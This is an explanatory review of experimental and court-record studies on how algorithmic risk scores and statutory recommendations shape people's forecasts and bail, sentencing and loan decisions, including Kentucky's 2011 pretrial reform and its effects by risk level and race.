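Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, even when it carries no information. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then guess what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The average guess was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. If risk scores have the same effect, a judge might stay close to a mistaken score even when the case file contains good reason to depart from it.

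In a second experiment, Vaccaro and Waldo lowered every COMPAS score by 3 points for one group and raised it by 3 for another, staying within the limits of the scale. The first group gave the 40 defendants an average risk rating of 3.88, and the second gave the same defendants 5.96. By their measure, raising the displayed score by one point raised the rating by about 0.57 points. This effect, which they call anchoring, is close to the influence of 0.61 in Green and Chen's first experiment. But unlike the wheel of fortune in the classic anchoring experiment, a COMPAS score is supposed to carry information, and participants could not have known it had been altered. Participants who deliberately gave the score slightly more weight than their own opinion would have produced the same results.

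Varying whether people see the prediction before or after making their own estimate can help separate the two explanations. An anchor should most influence people who have not yet formed an estimate, while advice can be just as useful afterwards. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues could not make this comparison because all their participants answered before seeing the program's prediction.

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, compared showing people a risk score from the start with showing it after they had made their own prediction. The 531 participants read about 40 people whom Pennsylvania courts had sentenced, and estimated how likely each was to be arrested again within three years. They got feedback but no score for the first 14 people, then a score but no feedback for the next 25. For those 25, about half the participants,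 chosen at random, saw the score along with the description, and the rest answered first, then saw the score and could revise their answer.

People who saw the score at the outset ended up an average of 16.1 percentage points from it, compared with 13.3 for people who answered before seeing it. Anchoring would predict the opposite. Those who answered first had started 18.8 points away, so they did respond to the score. Fogliato and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who had already given an opinion felt freer to accept the score, while the others may have wanted to show that they weren't just copying it. Accuracy was almost the same for those who answered first (57.6%) and the others (57.4%), whereas Green and Chen had found somewhat better forecasts among people who answered first.

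These results are consistent with people treating a score as advice and giving it partial weight no matter when they see it. That would be less worrying than a bias they can't control, but a defendant whose score is wrong would still have little protection. Whatever the reason, Vaccaro and Waldo's participants moved their predictions a long way towards scores that were deliberately off by 3 points.

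### Yes or no, or a probability

Three of the experiments can be compared on the share of yes-or-no answers that were correct:

| | When the score appeared | Person alone | Person with score | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and Waldo | With the description | 54.2% | 51.0% | 65.0% |
| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues | After a first answer | 60.2% | 61.6% | 68% |
| Fogliato and colleagues | After a first answer | 56.7% | 57.6% | 66.3% |

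On this evidence, showing people a score barely improves their predictions. The gain in the bottom row is not statistically significant and is only 9% of the gap between people alone and the score alone. Predicting no new arrest for everyone would have been right about 58% of the time, since 42% of the people in the sample were arrested again.

But Fogliato and colleagues also asked for a probability in every case, and those answers showed an improvement that the yes-or-no answers did not. The AUC of participants who answered before seeing the score rose from 0.601 to 0.629 once they saw it, a statistically significant gain that closed 28% of the gap to the score's own AUC of 0.701.

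Participants' probability estimates and yes-or-no predictions differed because participants did not convert one into the other consistently. When they put the chance of a new arrest below 50%, they still predicted one 26% of the time, rising to 44% for estimates of 40% to 49%. Only about a third always said yes above 50% and no below it, even though part of their pay depended on correct yes-or-no answers and this rule would have earned them the most. A score could therefore change a participant's estimate without changing her prediction. For example, she might think the chance is 48% and say yes, then see a score of 35%, lower her estimate to 43% and still say yes.

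Fogliato and colleagues consider several reasons for this, including haste and trouble with numbers. Some participants may also have thought it worse to miss a future arrest than to predict one wrongly. If so, their answers partly reflect that preference, and anyone who scored them by counting correct answers would treat it as a mistake about risk.

The same problem affects comparisons of false positives. Participants who saw the score predicted a new arrest for 58.2% of people, while the score exceeded 50% for only 29.5%, so their false positive rate was 50.6%, compared with 18.0% for the score. Fogliato and colleagues then lowered the score's cutoff until it predicted as many arrests as the participants did. Its false positive rate rose to 47.0%, so most of the difference had come from the participants predicting arrest more often. The score was still more accurate, missing 23.9% of those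 who had a new arrest, while the participants missed 31.4%. These rates, and the 42% of people who had a new arrest, imply that the score's accuracy at the lower cutoff was about 63%, which is about 5 percentage points above the participants' accuracy, rather than 9.

The way experimenters displayed the prediction also mattered. When Grgić-Hlača and colleagues showed the program's answer as a yes or a no, 87% of the changes participants made to their own answers brought them into agreement with it, compared with 68% when Fogliato and colleagues showed only a percentage. Their participants rarely treated a low percentage as a no. Only 14.8% of those who had said yes when the score was below 50% switched, compared with 49.8% of those who had said no when it was above 50%. A judge might likewise read "40%" as a warning, though a statistician would read it as a prediction of no arrest.

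### Does feedback help?

Feedback brought people closer to the true rate of violent arrests in Lin and colleagues' task, but it made forecasts worse in Green and Chen's. In one of the follow-ups by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants who learned the truth after every case were no more likely to follow the program than those who never learned it. Whether the program had mostly been right or mostly wrong in the first 20 cases also made no difference to how likely participants were to follow it.

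*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) found that people relied less on a tool's predictions after getting feedback on outcomes. The 493 participants answered 15 cases, seeing the tool's prediction after giving a first answer to each, and some also learned the outcomes. Everyone then answered 15 more cases without being told the outcomes. In one comparison, people who had seen outcomes earlier agreed with the tool in 66% of the later cases, compared with 76% for people who had not.

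The choice of cases may explain part of this. In ten of the first 15, two equally accurate models gave opposite answers, so one had to be wrong. Participants who saw outcomes probably saw the tool get about half of those ten cases wrong, although it was right in 66% of cases overall. They may have drawn a sensible conclusion from an unrepresentative sample, and a judge could do the same after a few memorable failures.

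That experiment also paid some participants twice as much for a correct yes as for a correct no, and others the reverse. This made no difference, and all groups predicted a new arrest in 57% to 59% of cases. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had found that money could shift people's answers, but they deducted up to 50 pence for the costlier error, and their groups were much smaller. Judges have far more at stake than the participants in either experiment, so these results are weak evidence about how judges respond to the consequences of a mistake.

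### Explaining the score

Green and Chen found no significant benefit from one kind of explanation of the risk score. Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, tested whether two kinds would help people use a score better. Their 559 participants each rated 30 Florida defendants on a scale from 0 to 10. The model that produced the risk scores had an AUC of 0.68.

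One kind of explanation listed the facts that had pushed the defendant's score up or down, such as age or prior convictions. The other kind, called counterfactual, showed three altered versions of the defendant for whom the model would have given the opposite result, for example someone older with fewer convictions. Each kind came in a fuller and a more selective version. Other participants saw the score without an explanation, or no score.

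| What participants saw | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|
| Score only | 56% |
| Score and full list of reasons | 54% |
| Score and the main reason in each direction | 47% |
| Score and varied counterfactuals | 45% |
| Score and selective counterfactuals | 38% |

The shares are based on the Brier measure, with 0% set at the performance of people without a score and 100% at the performance of the score alone. Every group that saw a score predicted better than the group without one, but none of the explanations significantly improved predictions compared with the plain score. Participants generally rated the explanations as moderately useful, but those who found them more useful did not predict better.

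One result favoured explanations. When the model was wrong, people who saw the varied counterfactuals did better than people who saw only the score. They did no better overall, so they probably lost about as much by departing from the score when it was right. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested many combinations of explanation and outcome, so a single positive result could easily be due to chance.

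Their participants did better than Green and Chen's in one respect. The score had more influence on people for whose defendants it happened to be more accurate, whether or not they saw an explanation. Participants did not adjust in the same way to how fair the score was.

### Race in the later experiments

Green and Chen found that scores raise forecasts more for Black defendants, and Noti and Chen partly replicated this. The later experiments weaken the evidence for it. Fogliato and colleagues' 2021 experiment found no significant racial difference in the score's influence, but they had decided in advance to count only results with p below 0.001. The gap in Green and Chen's first experiment (p = 0.02) would also have missed that threshold. Ibrahim and colleagues did not set such a strict threshold, and they also found no significant difference.

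Their participants lowered the score more for Black defendants than for white ones in every condition, the opposite of what Green and Chen found. One participant wrote that they had tended to lower Black defendants' scores because the algorithm would have absorbed some racism from its programmers. If many participants reasoned like this, the racial pattern depends partly on what people have heard about algorithms, and it could differ between judges or change over time.

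### From the survey to the courtroom

Around 900 of the 1,438 online workers who tried the 2021 survey failed one of its attention checks, and those who passed took a median of 10 seconds per assessment. Fogliato and colleagues repeated their test for anchoring without the fastest answers and reached the same conclusion. Rushing may still have lowered everyone's accuracy, although correct answers took only slightly longer than wrong ones.

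Grgić-Hlača and colleagues chose laypeople partly because judges differ in their experience with risk scores and in local attitudes to jail, which would make the effect of the advice harder to isolate. With random assignment, researchers can clearly measure how seeing a prediction affects people like the participants. They cannot tell whether judges would correct a score using information the algorithm had not used, because participants had little or no such information.

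Fogliato and colleagues would not be surprised if judges' forecasts followed much the same patterns as laypeople's. They are less sure that better forecasts would change judges' decisions. In their Pennsylvania records, sentences depended heavily on the seriousness of the offence. With criminal history held constant, each step up the state's scale of seriousness went with 63% higher odds of incarceration, but only 5% higher odds that a participant would predict a new arrest. Judges incarcerated 68% of people charged with drug felonies and 21% of those charged with drug misdemeanours, although almost equal shares were later rearrested (47% and 45%). More accurate forecasts would probably leave most of that gap in place, because differences in risk do not explain it.

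## From predicting to deciding: experiments on the weight people give to risk

Someone deciding whether to jail a defendant has to estimate the risk and judge how much weight to give it against other things, such as the defendant's liberty, needs or blame. A risk score is supposed to improve only the estimate. If it also changes the weight people give to risk, a better estimate may not lead to a better decision.

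Suppose a judge thinks that a defendant, Paul, has a 60% chance of missing court or facing a new arrest if she releases him. She counts such misconduct as a harm of 8 and jailing someone before trial as a harm of 5. The expected harm of releasing Paul is 0.60 × 8, or 4.8, which is less than 5, so she releases him. Now suppose she had seen a risk score that lowered her estimate to 57% but also led her to count misconduct as a harm of 10. The expected harm of releasing him would be 0.57 × 10, or 5.7, so she would jail him. She would do so despite the lower estimate because her cutoff for detention would have fallen further, from 62.5% (5 ÷ 8) to 50% (5 ÷ 10).

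Someone who knew only that Paul went to jail might wrongly conclude that the score had made him look riskier. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. Researchers can't infer a judge's forecast from her decision, because the decision also reflects aims they don't observe. Green and Chen point out that an experiment by the law professor Sonja Starr has this problem. She asked 83 law students to sentence hypothetical defendants, and those who saw a risk assessment gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one. The assessment may have changed their estimates of risk, the weight they gave to it, or both.

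### Measuring the estimate and the decision separately

In May 2020, Green and Chen tried to separate the two with 2,140 new participants from Mechanical Turk. Of these, 1,040 considered defendants awaiting trial and 1,100 considered applications for government home improvement loans, where avoiding defaults competes with helping people on low incomes. About half of each group saw a score, shown as a percentage with no recommendation. About three-quarters made decisions (release or detain, approve or reject) on 30 cases each, and the rest forecast the risk in 40 cases each.

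Green and Chen used the average forecast for each defendant as the risk that decision-makers perceived. The forecasts came from different people, because asking decision-makers for forecasts would have made them all think about risk, including those without a score. Green and Chen calculated each average from about 18 forecasts, separately for people with and without the score. They then estimated how the chance of detention rose with perceived risk. If the score affected only perceived risk, people with and without it should be equally likely to detain a defendant at the same perceived risk.

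| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, with score | Loan rejected, no score | Loan rejected, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.7% | 10.5% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| 40% | 41.6% | 39.8% | 14.7% | 30.7% |
| 60% | 70.2% | 78.8% | 36.3% | 61.6% |
| 80% | 88.5% | 95.4% | 65.0% | 85.2% |

In the pretrial task, participants who saw the score responded more strongly to differences in perceived risk. Each extra 10 points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention (the chance of detention divided by the chance of release) by 1.82 without the score and 2.39 with it. By these estimates, without the score Paul would have a 70% chance of detention at a perceived risk of 60%, and with the score he would have about a 74% chance at a perceived risk of 57%. In the loan task, the score roughly doubled the odds of rejection at every level of perceived risk.

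When people saw the score, average perceived risk fell from 40.6% to 38.9%, the detention rate from 44.5% to 42.1%, and the false positive rate from 26.9% to 24.4%. But detention fell more for white defendants (from 38.7% to 35.9%) than for Black defendants (from 47.7% to 45.5%). Green and Chen report that the racial gap in detention grew from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points, although the averages for the two groups imply a smaller increase, from 9.0 to 9.6.

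To find out how much of the disparity came from the change in weight, Green and Chen simulated decisions about 4,375 other defendants. The racial gap in detention was 5.6 points when the score changed only people's estimates of risk and 7.5 points when it also changed the weight they gave those estimates, so Green and Chen attribute 1.9 points to the change in weight. That change also reduced detention by 3.0 points for Black defendants and 4.9 for white defendants, and raised the share of decisions that matched the outcome from 57.7% to 60.4%. Better forecasts alone neither reduced detention nor raised that share. Whether the change in weight did harm therefore depends on how much a wider racial gap matters compared with fewer detentions and fewer mistakes. Some judges may need to give differences in risk more weight, since the New York judges who failed Rambachan's test responded too little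 to them.

The loan task had no such compensation. Seeing the score cut average perceived risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, but rejections did not fall (22.1% without the score, 23.1% with it). In the simulation, better forecasts alone would have reduced rejections to 14.9%, but the change in the weight people gave to risk brought them to 23.2%.

### Other explanations for the change

Green and Chen considered whether the score had made people more confident in their estimates, and found no difference in how confident participants said they were. They did not rule out that it made people's estimates more alike. Suppose everybody detains defendants whose risk they put above 50%. Ten people without a score give a defendant an average of 60%, but their estimates run from 30% to 90%, and only seven of them detain him. If a score pulls all ten estimates to between 55% and 65%, the average is still 60%,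 but now all ten detain him. For a defendant with an average of 40%, the same narrowing would lower the detention rate. The pretrial task produced this pattern, which could arise without anyone giving more weight to risk.

Loan rejections became more likely at every level of perceived risk, which greater agreement would not explain. How people use percentages may explain it. Someone who has never seen a score may answer 38% for a borrower who seems a bit doubtful, then learn from a few scores that 24% is the usual number for such a person. Her forecast could fall by 14 points while her opinion of the borrower and her decision stayed the same. Fogliato and colleagues' participants had also matched percentages to yes-or-no answers inconsistently.

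Green and Chen afterwards asked the decision-makers to divide 100 points among the aims a judge or loan officer should pursue. Those who had seen the score gave no more points to avoiding risk. Green and Chen conclude that participants had not noticed the change in their own behaviour. But participants might have given the same answers if their priorities had never changed, so the answers don't settle whether the score changed them.

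### Judges sentencing a poor or an affluent defendant

The defendant's wealth made a large difference to how judges responded to a risk assessment in an experiment by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*. They recruited 340 judges with sentencing experience and gave each a written account of one man convicted of a drug offence. In one version he was a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school, and in the other a computer technician with a degree. Half of the versions included a risk assessment, which was the same for both men and put the risk at moderate to high. Judges chose probation, jail or prison. These are the shares who chose jail or prison:

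| | No risk assessment | With risk assessment | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% | +15.4 |
| Relatively affluent defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% | −15.1 |

Judges were 13.7 percentage points less likely to incarcerate the poor defendant than the affluent one when they did not see the assessment, and 16.8 points more likely when they did. The assessment made incarceration more likely for the poor defendant and less likely for the affluent one, and the two effects differed by 30.5 points. They roughly cancelled out, so they don't show in the overall incarceration rate, which was about 53% with or without the assessment if each version went to the same number of judges.

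In passages that Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* quotes, Skeem and colleagues suggest that poverty affects a sentence in two opposite ways. It can make a crime seem less blameworthy, because the offender had fewer chances in life, and it can make another crime seem more likely. An assessment may turn the judge's attention from blame to risk, so that the same fact starts to count against the defendant. (Youth has a similar double effect, and judges in Virginia often show leniency to young people whom a risk score rates as dangerous.)

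This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Judges may have given more weight to risk, or they may have taken the same assessment to mean that the labourer was more dangerous than the technician. Skeem and colleagues mention the second possibility, and Green and Chen note that researchers can't tell the two apart from decisions alone.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. With about 85 judges for each version, a rough 95% confidence interval for the 30.5-point interaction is 10 to 50 points. Skeem and colleagues had tentatively predicted no interaction, so replication is more important than if they had predicted the result. The interaction held after they adjusted for the judges' sex, race, politics and jurisdiction.

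### Risk labels in juvenile court

In another experiment, court staff changed their forecasts a great deal in response to a risk label but showed little sign of changing their decisions. McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023), in *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, surveyed 309 people who worked in juvenile justice, 79% of them probation officers and 15% judges or magistrates. All read about Michael, a 15-year-old arrested for the first time, for simple assault. He was labelled low, moderate, high or very high risk, and described as either Black or white. Participants estimated his chance of committing another crime within a year. They then learned that he had tested positive for marijuana while on probation, and said how likely they were to order or recommend placing him in a residential facility.

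People's average estimate of the chance of a new crime was 17% with the low-risk label, 37% with moderate and 53% with high or very high. Estimates varied widely among people given the same label, from 0% to 50% for low risk. The label had no significant direct effect on placement, and the sanctions people chose did not differ significantly by label either. Those who gave higher estimates were somewhat more willing to send Michael away, by about 0.19 points for each extra point of estimated risk. That link may reflect people's existing attitudes more than the label, because someone with a dark view of teenagers could give both a high estimate and a harsh recommendation.

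Participants put their chance of ordering or recommending placement at only about 10% on average, which left little room for a label to matter. McPhee and colleagues also asked for the estimate before the decision, an order Green and Chen avoided because it might make everyone think about risk. No group judged Michael without a label, so the experiment can't show what adding an assessment does. McPhee and colleagues dropped 221 people for failing questions about the case, and those who had read about a Black youth or a very high risk were dropped more often. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in more than what they read.

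Race did not significantly affect how the risk label influenced placement. Participants estimated a slightly higher chance of a new crime for the white boy (41%) than for the Black boy (36%), the reverse of what Green and Chen's first experiments would suggest. Judges and magistrates gave lower estimates than the other staff on some questions. For a generic youth with a moderate-risk label, they put the chance of a violent offence at 19%, compared with 26% for the rest.

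### Warnings about the score

In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on written warnings to keep judges from giving COMPAS scores too much weight. *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested such warnings on 878 American laypeople who had served on juries, using fifty past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of the chance of a new crime, but not their bail decisions. Participants also became no better at picking out the defendants who went on to reoffend. Putting the warnings in plainer language made no real difference, and neither did telling participants how inaccurate the predictions were.

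So a warning can change people's estimates without changing their decisions, much as the labels did in McPhee and colleagues' experiment. Stronger measures did affect decisions, but unhelpfully. When Engel and Grgić-Hlača combined prominent graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers, participants followed the advice less in the cases where it was closer to the truth. The warning made them distrust the predictions without helping them tell good ones from bad ones, whereas the court wanted judges to discount a score when they had reason to.

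More encouragingly, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports that such warnings reduced the bias people picked up from an AI system.

### What a single case leaves out

Skeem and colleagues chose a case in which either probation or incarceration would have been reasonable, because a defendant's wealth is most likely to sway a judge in such cases. In many real cases, the seriousness of the crime or the length of the record leaves the judge less choice. If one case in ten were like theirs and the assessment had no effect in the other nine, the 30.5-point interaction would average out to about 3 points across a judge's caseload. They also tested only one offence and one level of risk, and a low score might have helped the poor defendant.

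A written case also leaves out most of what happens in a courtroom, including what the lawyers say. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many facts when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A score may matter less to a judge who has that recommendation, or it may influence her mainly by changing what the prosecutor recommends. Skeem and colleagues expect both wealth and the assessment to have weaker effects in a real courtroom.

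The labourer and the technician were invented defendants, so there is no later behaviour to show which judges were right about them. The experiment measured a change in disparity but could not measure a change in accuracy.

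## Kentucky: judges given scores, then recommendations

Most of the experiments showed people a score without recommending a decision. Courts usually introduce scores and recommendations together, which makes it hard to tell which of them changed judges' decisions. Kentucky introduced them separately. Its courts had used statistical risk assessments since 1976, and in June 2011 a new law added recommendations.

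### The points and the law

From March 2011 to June 2013, Kentucky used one fixed version of an instrument called the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment. After each arrest, a court employee known as a pretrial officer interviewed the defendant, answered 12 yes-or-no questions and added up the points:

| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| No verified local address for the past 12 months | 2 |
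| No verified means of support | 1 |
| Current charge is a Class A, B or C felony | 1 |
| Another charge already pending | 7 |
| Missed court before on a felony or misdemeanour, or has an active warrant for it | 2 |
| Missed court before on a criminal traffic charge | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour convictions | 2 |
| Prior felony convictions | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | 1 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
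| Prior conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Daniel, the invented 21-year-old shoplifter, would get 7 points for his open charge, 2 for his conviction and 2 for the court date he missed, for a total of 11, which would make him a moderate risk. If the officer could not verify his address or any means of support, Daniel would get 3 more points and become a high risk, even though his criminal record was the same.

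Within 24 hours of the booking, the officer telephoned a judge, who set bail in a few minutes. The defendant was not on the call, and no prosecutor had reviewed the charges. The judge heard the police account of what had happened, so she had some private information. If the officer mentioned the risk assessment, the judge heard only the risk level, which was the same for a defendant with 6 points as for one with 13.

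The new law, House Bill 463, took effect on June 8, 2011, after a decade of growth in the state's jails and prisons. It required judges to consider the risk level during these phone calls, which had previously been optional. It also recommended release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants, and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk."

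Under the section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes on *Pretrial release and bail options*, the court "shall order" release without money up front for a defendant who poses a low risk of flight, is likely to appear and is unlikely to endanger others. But the judge decides whether a defendant fits that description. The wording in force by 2014, in *Section 431.066*, required her to consider the risk assessment along with other factors, so a low score alone didn't require release.

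The recommendation was also far more lenient than the judges had been. In the months before the law, 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges had set no money bail in only about a third of cases. Albright calculates that a recommendation designed to match existing practice would have covered only scores below 4, instead of below 14. The legislature could have used the same scores to make judges harsher by setting the cutoff at 2.

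### What happened after the law

Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, published the first study of the reform, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, in 2018. Using records of more than a million criminal cases, she compared bail decisions and their results before and after June 2011. She looked for a sudden break at the date of the law, so she measured the effect of everything that changed then, including the new recommendation and the duty to consider the risk level.

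Judges changed what they ordered. The Intercept (2020) reported that in the first months, the share of defendants released without having to post money rose by 13 percentage points, and rose more for those at low or moderate risk. The share who left jail rose much less. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) put the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants at 63% before the law and 67% after it. They estimate that the rate would have risen by 37 points instead of four if judges had always followed the recommendation. That would bring the rate to 100%, which assumes that nobody would have stayed in jail for another reason, such as a warrant from another county.

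The release rate probably rose less than the use of release without money because many defendants would have paid bail. A defendant who has $500 is better off if the judge stops demanding it, but he would have gone home either way. Only defendants who could not have paid, or could not have paid quickly, add to the number released.

Judges' responses also varied widely. Some released more than 70% of their low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and others released almost none that way. The median judge released 37% without money bail, overriding the recommendation in nearly two-thirds of the cases it covered.

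Even the early changes faded. Within a couple of years the release rate was lower than before the reform, and by the beginning of 2016 more than half of the initial rise in release without money bail had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. A return to old habits would be easy to understand, since judges needed only a few words to override a recommendation. A change of instrument may also have contributed, because Kentucky adopted the PSA in July 2013 and judges may have reacted differently to the new scores.

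Stevenson found that missed court dates and new arrests both increased slightly. Some increase is likely whenever courts release more people, even if judges choose them well, and people who have deposited no money have less to lose by missing court. So the increase doesn't show that judges became worse at identifying risky defendants. They released slightly more people, and a small increase in leniency would produce these results with no change in accuracy. But Kentucky did not get the result that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated, in which an algorithm jailed far fewer people with no increase in crime.

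Kentucky later took some of these decisions away from judges. The Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* page describes a protocol under which pretrial staff can release low- and moderate-risk people charged with certain lesser offences without contacting a judge. In *No Money Bail, No Problems*, Albright (2025) studied a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences without bail, and nobody could override the rule. Time in detention fell by 43%, while missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points. New arrests rose by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

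### Separating the recommendation from the score

Stevenson measured the combined effect of the law. Albright wanted to isolate the effect of the recommendation, which was possible because some Kentucky judges already heard risk levels before June 2011. When the law passed, these judges learned nothing new about Daniel, who was a moderate risk both before and after. If one of them demanded money bail from him in May but not in July, the recommendation is the likely reason.

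The April 2025 version of Albright's paper covers more than 130,000 first bail decisions from March 18, 2011, when Kentucky last changed the points, to June 30, 2013. The roughly 150-page House Bill 463 also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. That could have changed which defendants came before judges, so Albright dropped those offences from the data. The outcome is whether the judge set "lenient bail", meaning no money bail, not whether the defendant got out.

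The first of Albright's two designs uses high-risk defendants as a comparison group, because the law recommended nothing for them. If judges had become more lenient for some unrelated reason, such as crowded jails, high-risk defendants should have benefited too, but they didn't. The rate of lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants started at 31% and rose by about 15 percentage points more than it did for high-risk defendants, a relative increase of about 50%.

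This figure is compatible with Stevenson's modest results. The rate rose by about half, from 31% to about 46%, but remained far below the 100% that the law recommended. Albright also measures judges' orders, which changed more than actual releases did, and the data end before most of the fading that Stevenson describes.

The design depends on the assumption that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the law. They did before the law passed, but Albright has less than three months of data from that period to check this.

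Albright then estimated the effect separately for every score from 0 to 13. The increases ranged from 10 to 20 percentage points and were not concentrated among the safest defendants. The rate rose by 14.8 points from 60% for defendants with a score of 0, and by 10.1 points from 18% for those with a score of 13. Below the high-risk line, then, the recommendation mostly made judges more lenient at all scores and did little to make them distinguish safer defendants from riskier ones.

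The second design compares defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. Defendants with 13 points got the recommendation but those with 14 did not, although their risk was nearly the same. After the law, being just below the line raised the chance of lenient bail by 12.7 percentage points. Not all of that increase came from the recommendation, because the judge also heard "moderate" instead of "high", and defendants just below the line were less likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when being just below the line raised the chance by 6.5 points. Subtracting that from 12.7 leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation.

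A remaining complication is that the law also made judges consider the risk level, so both the level and the recommendation were new to a judge who had never asked about the level. Albright estimates how common this was by looking at the line between low and moderate risk. Defendants on both sides of that line got the same recommendation, so any jump in judges' decisions there should come from the words "low" and "moderate". If judges had rarely heard the levels before the law, the jump should have been much smaller then than afterward.

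| Advantage in lenient bail from being just below the line | Before the law | After the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between moderate and high (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Between low and moderate (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

At the lower line, the jump before the law was 80% as large as the jump after it (7.9 ÷ 9.9). Albright infers that judges were already using risk levels in about 80% of cases. In the other 20%, the law introduced the level as well, and its effect has to come off the 6.2 points:

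effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.20 × effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high"

The effect of the label is unknown, but the figures limit it. If the whole 6.5-point jump before the law came from the label, and judges used the label in 80% of cases, its full effect was 6.5 ÷ 0.80, or 8.1 points. If the jump came entirely from felony convictions, the label had no effect. The recommendation therefore added between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants just above the line got lenient bail, so this is a relative increase of about 30% to 40%. (An earlier version of the paper, from March 2024, put it at 50%.)

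The 80% is the least reliable number in this calculation because it is a ratio of two estimates, and the one from before the law is based on less than three months of cases. If judges had used the levels in only half of cases, the same calculation would put the recommendation's effect anywhere from about zero to 6.2 points. Albright's range is too narrow because it is calculated as if the 80% were exact.

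A simpler check avoids the problem by looking only at defendants who were so obviously safe that no judge needed a score to see it. They faced only a misdemeanour charge and had 0 points on the risk score, which meant no record, no open case and a stable address. Hearing "low risk" would have told the judge almost nothing, but the share of these defendants given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. This is the clearest evidence that a recommendation changes decisions without improving predictions, although these defendants make up only 7% of cases and a recommendation might work differently where the judge is less sure.

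The jumps in the table also suggest that judges responded crudely to the labels. A defendant with 5 points was much more likely to get lenient bail than one with 6, although the only difference between them might be that one had a job. Between 6 and 13 points, judges' leniency hardly varied. Albright suggests that once a defendant had several risk factors to discuss, judges could not easily tell a low moderate score from a high one. If so, the three categories left out information in the points that judges could not recover for themselves.

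### Why a recommendation would change a decision

Albright's explanation is that a judge risks more blame by being lenient, since mistaken releases come to light, unlike mistaken detentions. A recommendation from the legislature reduces that risk, because she can point out that she did what the law advised.

Suppose a judge thinks Daniel has a 30% chance of getting into trouble if she releases him. She expects blame worth 10 if he does, and counts jailing him as a harm worth 2 on the same scale. Her expected blame for releasing him is 0.30 × 10, or 3, which is more than 2, so she sets money bail that he can't pay. The legislature then recommends releasing people like him, and she expects to share the blame, so her part of it would be only 6. Her expected blame falls to 1.8, which is less than 2, and she releases him even though her forecast is still 30%. The recommendation would make her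 give risk less weight, whereas seeing a score seemed to make people give it more weight in Green and Chen's loan experiment.

After Kentucky judges began receiving recommendations, lenient bail rose for low- and moderate-risk defendants, including the obviously safe ones, and stayed the same for high-risk defendants. This pattern would be expected if recommendations reduce blame. If they only informed judges about risk, judges who already knew the risk levels should have carried on as before.

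That is good evidence against the idea that recommendations only give judges information. It is weaker evidence that judges feared blame, because other motives would produce the same pattern. Some judges may have obeyed a statute specifying what the court "shall order". Others may have agreed with the legislature that the jails were too full. Overriding a recommendation also took slightly more effort than following it, because the judge had to give a reason. The bail records don't show which of these motives judges acted on, or whether they feared blame.

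Albright's direct evidence about blame is a handful of examples. In New York City, judges said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed people, partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. The Milwaukee case suggests that a recommendation can also expose an official to blame for being more lenient than it advises. Stevenson and Doleac also suggest that a low score could protect a judge from political criticism for a lenient sentence.

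If judges followed the law to avoid blame, it is a little puzzling that the effect faded, because they could still point to the law in 2016. Perhaps they found that it protected them less than they had hoped, or perhaps they had followed it at first because it was new. Nobody has tested either possibility.

### Race, judges and counties

Stevenson and Albright appear to disagree about race. Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in release once she allowed for trends that differed across the state. Albright found that the recommendation widened the gap between Black and white defendants with the same score. That finding is in the March 26, 2024 version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, but the April 2025 version does not include the analysis of race.

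Before the law took effect, low- and moderate-risk defendants got lenient bail at about the same rate whether they were white (31.2%) or Black (29.8%). The recommendation then raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. The difference between these increases was statistically significant and appeared across the range of scores that triggered the recommendation. High-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation, showed no consistent racial gap before or after.

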